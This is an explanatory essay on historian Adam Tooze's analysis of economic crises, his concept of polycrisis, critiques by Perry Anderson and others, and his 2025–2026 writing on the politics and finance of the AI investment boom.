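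On 15 March the Federal Reserve said it would buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries. Eight days later it dropped the limit, and by the end of April it had bought well over $1 trillion. It also reopened the swap lines. According to Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*, their use peaked at a lower level than in 2008 but grew about as much over two months as it had after Lehman failed. Japan benefited most this time.

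Tooze concludes that this is an age of "crisis-fighting." Central banks have practiced their methods and can stop a panic quickly, but they leave the causes in place. Hedge funds could still buy bonds with borrowed money, and the world could still have another pandemic. At the end of *Shutdown*, he compares the situation to walking an endless tightrope. In *A Historian of Economic Crisis on the Fire This Time*, Tooze attributes the failure to prepare for the pandemic partly to the habits of financial experts. Scientists had warned of one for decades, but people who think about financial risk had not imagined disease as a threat.

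By June 2022, American consumer prices were rising by about 9 percent a year, and the Federal Reserve had to raise interest rates sharply, a move Tooze opposed. He has also said that his writing on 2008 helped inspire President Biden's large stimulus of early 2021, which many economists think added to the inflation. The episode supports his claim that one rescue can contribute to the next crisis, but also suggests he underestimated the risks of a rescue he favored.

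### Polycrisis

Tooze's best-known term for these events is polycrisis, which means several crises of different kinds that interact, making the whole more dangerous than the sum of its parts. He took it from the French thinker Edgar Morin, who had used it in *Homeland Earth*, written with Anne Brigitte Kern. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, revived it in the mid-2010s. Tooze was using it by 2021 and made it famous with a *Financial Times* column in October 2022.

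The interaction is the important part of the definition. The pandemic closed factories, and the shortages helped push up prices. Central banks then raised interest rates, which left poor countries with dollar debts less to spend on hospitals and flood defenses. Each step made the next problem worse, and no single expert was responsible for the whole chain. Tooze thinks that people in the 1970s could still argue about one main cause and cure, but that this is no longer possible. In a passage quoted in the Brooklyn Rail's *On Adam Tooze* (2023), he rejects "monistic theories" that trace every crisis to capitalism.

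In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Cant (2025) objects that the word "polycrisis" describes the world's troubles without explaining them. He compares it to a spider's web, with the crises around the edge and the state in the middle, trying to cope. The threads between the crises show only that one makes another worse, not where any of them came from. Cant thinks this leads readers to ask how governments can stabilize the system instead of whether to replace it.

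Tooze concedes much of this. In *Chartbook 343*, from early 2025, he calls polycrisis "underspecified" and "a weak theory," and says that this is why he likes it. Thinkers such as Marx, Gramsci and Keynes worked before most of the growth in carbon emissions, and he doubts that their theories can explain a world that has changed so much. In his view, a vague word reminds people that they do not yet understand this world, which they might forget if they had a more precise one.

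That is a reasonable defense of a slogan, but it does not answer Cant's objection, because a reminder that something needs explaining is not an explanation. Tooze's books explain more than the word does. His account of how bank rules weakened the Treasury market in 2020 identifies a cause, an effect and the firms that connected them, and other researchers can check it.

### Starting in the middle

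The British Marxist historian Perry Anderson (2019) made the most thorough criticism of Tooze's method in *Situationism à l'envers?*, a New Left Review essay on *Crashed* and Tooze's two books about the world wars. Anderson admires all three books and thinks no other work on the crash comes close to *Crashed* in range and detail. But he objects that Tooze always begins in the middle of events, with officials already struggling to cope, and treats the causes of their trouble as given.

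Anderson writes that *Crashed* disposes of the origins of the crisis in "three trifling sentences in a work of six hundred pages." He looks for them in the slowdown of the rich economies since the 1970s, which drove money out of production and into finance. He also thinks Tooze gives American officials too much credit for choices that only the dollar made possible. When Austria's Kreditanstalt bank collapsed in 1931, President Hoover ran a large deficit, but he raised taxes the next year because the gold standard exposed the dollar to a run. President Obama did not face that risk. In Europe after 2008, treaties limited governments' deficits and the powers of the central bank. Yet the index of *Crashed* has no entry for the Maastricht Treaty, which created the euro.

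Anderson is largely right about the dollar and the treaty. The mechanism *Crashed* describes depends on who can create which currency. Tooze acknowledges this early in the book but spends much longer on what officials did.

The long slowdown is less convincing as a rival explanation. Anderson himself points out that Japan, which had grown slowly since its property bubble burst, came through the Lehman panic with its financial system "little shaken," because its banks were less involved with American ones. The slowdown may explain why finance grew so large, but finding out which banks would run short of dollars in 2008 requires the kind of detail Tooze collects. Japan is still a serious omission, because its central bank had tried many of the Federal Reserve's supposedly new methods years earlier, including zero interest rates and buying bonds with newly created money.

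In *Chartbook on Shutdown #2* (2021), Tooze replied that Anderson was right that he starts in the middle of events but wrong to call this an evasion. He argues that everyone has to think and act from the middle of events, without knowing at the outset which deeper structures matter. In his view, a historian who begins at the beginning has already decided what the causes were and hides that decision in a smooth story. Tooze also accepts the politics that go with his method, writing that the best anyone can hope for under capitalism is "pragmatic crisis management in the form of punctual adjustments without illusion of permanency."

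Tooze's former doctoral student Barnaby Raine gives another reason for the method. When Raine read *Crashed* in manuscript, he could not see how Tooze thought politics and the economy were related until Tooze explained that he was following Bruno Latour in refusing to treat them as separate. Readers of the published book have to work this out for themselves, which may be why Anderson read a deliberate choice as an omission.

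Tooze was less polite in a 2024 interview, which Nate Holdren (2026) quotes in *Liberal Egalitarianism and Object Permanence*. Tooze called Anderson's position "degenerate academic Marxism" and contrasted it with his own engagement with policy. Holdren, who is also a Marxist, grants that Anderson has kept his distance from activism but points to his decades of work building New Left Review and the publisher Verso. Holdren also notes that few ordinary people have access to the policy circles where Tooze is engaged.

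Tooze advises staying "inside the machine" because he believes the people who run it will explain it. He told New York Magazine that it is "absolutely staggering what they will say out loud." In *Crashed*, for example, he quotes a central banker who told him that, given their long relationship with the Federal Reserve, "we didn't expect to have any difficulty getting hold of dollars." Tooze found this assumption astonishingly bold. Anderson reads the same remark as evidence that the rescue took no courage, since American and European banks were so closely connected that the Federal Reserve had to save both.

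Kuttner, a liberal who wants stricter control of banks, expects *Crashed* to stand for a long time as "the authoritative account," though he finds it sometimes repetitive. He thinks it neglects the trade treaties that spread deregulation. He also criticizes its treatment of the American savings and loan associations, mortgage lenders that failed in large numbers in the 1980s. Tooze attributes their failure to lending at fixed rates while the interest they paid to savers rose. Kuttner blames reckless speculation, which a 1982 law had allowed, and fraud, for which prosecutors charged hundreds of executives.

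Kuttner also wanted more about Janet Yellen, who became head of the Federal Reserve in 2014 and whom *Crashed* first mentions on page 503. Obama had all but promised the job to Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Elizabeth Warren, a newly elected senator who had clashed with Summers over the bailouts, helped Yellen get the job by organizing other Democrats to warn Obama that the Senate would reject Summers. Yellen kept the bond purchases going longer because she worried about jobs and wages.

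## How Tooze came to write about AI, and what he argues

Tooze came to AI through computer chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to the advanced chips that AI systems run on. Farrell and Newman explain in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* that the rule applied to any manufacturer, American or foreign, that used certain American software or technology. Since makers of advanced chips everywhere depend on American equipment, the US government could restrict what a factory in Taiwan sold to a buyer in China.

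A year later, Washington was preparing to close the loopholes. In *Chip wars, deglobalization, a maverick economist & Russia reorienting*, Tooze (2023) remarked that regular readers would have noticed Chartbook's focus on semiconductors. The post mentions AI only as a reason for the controls, because it is useful for surveillance, supercomputers and hypersonic missiles.

In 2024 he turned to Silicon Valley's politics, just after Donald Trump chose J. D. Vance, a senator and former venture capitalist, as his running mate. The day after Trump's choice, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded one of the largest venture capital firms, released a video backing Trump, according to The Economist's *JD Vance's rise to Republican VP pick*. On 21 July Tooze published a post, almost certainly Chartbook 300, on what he calls the Vance-Andreessen connection.

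He was also writing about how chip companies raise money. In August 2024 he called Intel "the weak link in the chip strategy of Bidenomics" and described how it was using financial engineering to pay for new factories. That November he opened an issue of Top Links with loans that use chips as collateral. His May 2025 essay *Red AI* is the exception because it is about using the technology. He had translated Mao's *Little Red Book* with help from ChatGPT, which then wrote a revolutionary program for the United States, something the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek would not write.

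AI became one of Tooze's main subjects in September 2025. On the 19th, he and Cameron Abadi began a series about it on *Ones and Tooze*, opening with the figure of $400 billion in infrastructure spending. Four days later he published *Malign coincidence*, his first major essay on the politics of the AI boom. He uses "hyperscaling" to mean the trillion-dollar build-out of computing capacity. The companies behind most of it, mainly Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, are called hyperscalers. In the essay he calls the build-out the only investment boom in the West to rival the one behind China's growth, and he leaves the technical questions for later posts.

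The sums have grown since then. In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, Tooze (2026) cited an estimate that investment in data centers and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. Companies are borrowing much of this money. In *AI in the bond market*, Tooze cited a forecast from the investment firm Apollo that hyperscalers will be five of the ten largest borrowers in the market for safer American corporate bonds by 2030.

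### The "malign coincidence"

In *Malign coincidence*, Tooze set out to explain why the heads of the big technology companies were courting Trump when their industry had a reputation for being liberal. He thinks the momentum of the investment explains this much better than ideology or greed. He also warns against confusing the hyperscalers with Andreessen's firm or Palantir, a data company that loudly supports Trump's project. Both companies have their own interests and beliefs but are much smaller.

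His explanation begins with the time horizons of Trump's movement and the hyperscalers. Trump's movement wants to remake American institutions permanently and has until the 2028 election to secure a successor, presumably Vance. The hyperscalers believe that whoever builds the most computing power and the best models in the next few years will control what comes after. Both groups therefore think the long-term future will be settled by 2028. Neither worries much about what happens in five or ten years, when the damage from weaker courts, erratic tariffs or fewer visas for engineers would normally begin to trouble a large company. Tooze points out that this reverses the usual complaint about democracy, that politicians think only of the next election while investors are patient.

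In Tooze's view, the companies mainly need the federal government, including its regulators and courts, not to obstruct them. They already have plenty of cash, and investors will supply more. Trump suits them because he has few fixed convictions, likes big numbers and is not committed to breaking up monopolies. His hostility to wind and solar power makes electricity more expensive, but Tooze expects that to raise the companies' costs only slightly, and Trump has helped them build in the Gulf states, which have energy to spare.

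Trump gets a boom in return. His tariffs had shaken the stock market in the spring of 2025, and spending on AI restored optimism. Tooze quotes Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times*, who noticed that AI also gives chief executives something to discuss with investors instead of Trump. This helps protect him from criticism by business.

Tooze calls this an alliance of convenience. Trump's movement and the AI boom arose separately, happened to coincide, and do not need each other in any deep sense. He thinks the companies made their approach only because the 2024 election was too close to call and they wanted to be safe whoever won. This is why the coincidence is "malign" rather than a conspiracy, and why the alliance can break.

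Tooze drew a four-box grid that combines the success or failure of Trump's movement with the success or failure of AI. He left the boxes empty but asked questions about two of them. The entries for the other two in this table follow from his argument.

| | AI delivers what its backers promise | The AI boom collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Trump's movement keeps power** | Tooze asks how long the alliance could last | Trump loses the boom that kept business quiet |
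| **Trump's movement loses power** | The companies need a new understanding with the Democrats | Tooze asks what a Democratic comeback would look like amid the wreckage |

He expected the answer to start taking shape in 2026.

### What happened to the alliance in 2026

Trump's alliance with technology billionaires and AI companies lasted at least until the autumn. *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance* (Hart-Landsberg, 2026) quotes the news site Axios, which found Trump more consistent about this "all-in alliance" than about anything else.

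But some AI companies no longer wanted Washington to stay out. In November Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a power to block training is the sort of obstruction Tooze thought the industry was trying to avoid.

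This does not refute Tooze outright, because he was writing about the hyperscalers, and Anthropic is their customer. But opinion is divided even among the hyperscalers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, had backed an earlier call by Amodei for a slowdown in September. Tooze's account fits companies that mostly sell computing power better than it fits people who build the models and say they are afraid of them.

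Tooze had already commented on such appeals in the *Financial Times* on 2 October. In the Arabic version of the column, published by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, he writes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of spreading panic to get rules that would protect their shaky monopolies. He doesn't say whether he agrees, but he describes the leading figures in AI as businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Trump's adviser David Sacks made the same accusation against the November plan, calling it "regulatory capture."

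The suspicion is reasonable but hard to prove. A large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor, so the rules could help Anthropic, though Amodei could still be sincere. The rules would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, and the waiting period would hold back the leading companies most.

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democratic candidates in many places campaigned for tighter controls on data centers, and their victories will probably bring stricter rules, according to *The AI Boom Meets Its Political Limit* (2026), from the small political newsletter Moveable Feed. It adds that data centers were seldom the main issue and that candidates tied them to electricity bills, water and tax breaks. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* also interprets the results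 as a sign of growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley.

The election suggests that Trump's circle and the hyperscalers were wrong to think they could settle the future so quickly, though it cannot show that Tooze was wrong about what they believed in 2025. He had listed a bad midterm result among the risks to their alliance, but he expected AI to distract people from Trump's policies. Instead, by 2026 AI was unpopular enough for Trump's opponents to campaign against it.

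The boom had not ended. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, in what its backers billed as the largest stock-market debut ever. *The Superintelligence Racket*, published by In These Times, puts the banks' fees at $550 million. With Trump's party weaker and AI still attracting money, events were moving toward the part of the grid where the companies have to come to terms with the Democrats, and Tooze had asked no question about that part. He still uses the phrase "malign coincidence". Just after the vote, he wrote in *Top Links 1277 AI imports* (Tooze, 2026) that the coincidence was producing "both radicalization and deep irony."

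### Who is building it?

By the summer of 2026 Tooze was more alarmed. In *What times are these?* that June, he described a panel in Berlin on "Crisis and Transformation" at which sensible colleagues argued for municipal socialism, stable prices and European regulation. He agreed with most of it but felt like "the mad uncle in the attic, crying fire!"

A month later, Tooze (2026) marked the 250th anniversary of the United States with *Alien v. Predator or MAGA meets AI*, in which he described a panel in Beijing. Science students had asked him how a technology that gave them such powers could also threaten their work and culture. He first answered with Marx, who wrote that under capitalism people's own labor confronts them as an alien force, but he got blank stares. He then turned to the film *Oppenheimer*. Like the atomic bomb, he said, AI may transform the world in ways that nobody can calculate,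 and "we" are pushing ahead with it anyway.

Tooze mainly wants to know who that "we" is. J. Robert Oppenheimer and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun worked under state control, and Tooze thinks they helped build the state they served. AI draws on private technology, private money and what he calls the "giant unfettered egos" of its entrepreneurs. He admits the contrast is not absolute, since private firms worked on the bomb and government money helped create Silicon Valley. The Pentagon also intervenes when a new model seems to threaten national security. But neither Biden nor Trump settled who should direct the technology, and Tooze thinks the companies and their investors still direct it.

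The state guides investment on this scale in China, but in the United States a handful of companies have produced a boom of similar size by themselves. The risk has spread through the population. The poorest fifth of Americans now keep 15 percent of their wealth in stocks, twice the share in 1998, and the richest 1 percent keep at least half of theirs. AI firms also finance one another. A chip company can invest in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy chips from that company. The chip company's sales rise even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

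### A labour share of 20 percent

Tooze ends the July essay with a graph from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank owned by the world's central banks. In one scenario, the share of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits falls to 20 percent over the next forty years. He calls this extreme but says that the AI industry is working toward it and that investors are betting trillions of dollars on it.

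For comparison, the International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income, close to half. A fall from there to 20 percent would not necessarily make workers poorer, because total pay also depends on the size of the economy:

total pay = labour share × national income

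Suppose national income is 100 today and workers receive 50. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, it reaches 221 after forty years, and a 20 percent share gives workers 44. They end up worse off while everyone else's income more than triples. If AI raises growth to 4 percent, the economy reaches 480 and workers receive 96, nearly twice as much as now. Whether workers gain or lose in the scenario therefore depends on how fast the BIS expects the economy to grow, which Tooze does not discuss. He also does not discuss how easily machines would have to replace people for workers' share to fall that far. If AI mostly made workers more productive, employers would still need them and could not so easily keep the gains.

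His claim that investors are all betting on a labour share of 20 percent is also too strong. To earn 10 percent a year on the whole $10.3 trillion build-out, they would need about $1 trillion, or roughly 3 percent of GDP. Because chips go out of date quickly, they might need 30 percent a year instead, or about 9 percent of GDP. Even if all of that came out of wages, the labour share would fall only to about 41 percent, so investors can make money from AI without anything like the collapse in the graph. Tooze is right that a large payoff for them probably means a smaller share for workers.

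### Why he rejects the Manhattan Project comparison

Tooze had used the atomic bomb to explain AI in July, but he rejected the comparison in the October column. Trump's White House had likened its Genesis Mission, a government AI program, to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Caixin ran the column in Chinese six days later, under a headline that begins with "no."

He thinks the comparison makes the present look better than it is, because it brings to mind brilliant scientists who struggled with their consciences and helped to defeat fascism. Also, the first bombs could destroy only cities, and nuclear weapons did not threaten civilization until the hydrogen bomb came in the 1950s. He recommends *Dr. Strangelove* for that period, Stanley Kubrick's film in which a rogue general starts a nuclear war.

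Even that film leaves out the money. Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, but the government paid and made the decisions. AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. Prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, so in today's money the nuclear spending comes to about the projected cost of the AI build-out. The companies would spend that amount in eight years instead of fifty-seven.

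The next day, in *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) added an argument from Esteban Actis, whom he describes as a colleague. Actis argues that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, but stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the American economy, so nobody with the power to slow the boom has any incentive to do so.

The midterms gave this some support. Fear that data centers would become harder to build and finance helped push the technology-heavy Nasdaq 11 percent below its record, and chip stocks fell even more. Investors were reacting to the possibility of tighter rules, and a complete halt would presumably do much more damage. Yet Anthropic could still sell its shares two weeks later. Markets can evidently absorb some bad news about AI, and a delay of 60 to 90 days is very different from canceling the technology.

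Tooze's history of the pandemic also counts against the idea that governments can never accept such a loss. In 2020 they closed much of the economy to save lives, and the Federal Reserve contained the panic that followed. It could lend to banks again if AI shares collapsed, though it could not make unused data centers worth what they had cost. The market makes stopping AI expensive and gives many people a reason to oppose a halt, but it does not make stopping impossible.

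Tooze draws the same contrast between state and private control in July and October, but his view of the comparison with the bomb changed. In July he thought it was a useful way to convey the scale of the danger, provided that people remembered who was in charge. By October he thought it did harm, because everyone knows that the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war. He makes the same complaint about comparisons with fascism, which lost, and with the Cold War, which the West won. He writes that people turn to history because they are uncertain, and come away with a story that ends well. He thinks their situation may have no precedent.

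The danger he had in mind also grew. In July he was mostly concerned with work, culture and the division of income, and he said of AI's power to transform the world: "It may. It may not. We don't know." In October he wrote of "world-threatening technologies" and imagined the world ending "in a whirl of tech jargon, Californian lifestyles and financial engineering."

That sentence is conditional, and Tooze has not gone much further. He treats existential risk as a serious possibility, and his argument is about who could stop AI if it became necessary and what they would lose by doing so. He gives no probability of a catastrophe and does not explain how AI would cause one, whether by escaping human control or by helping someone build a weapon. He also does not propose a rule that would prevent one.
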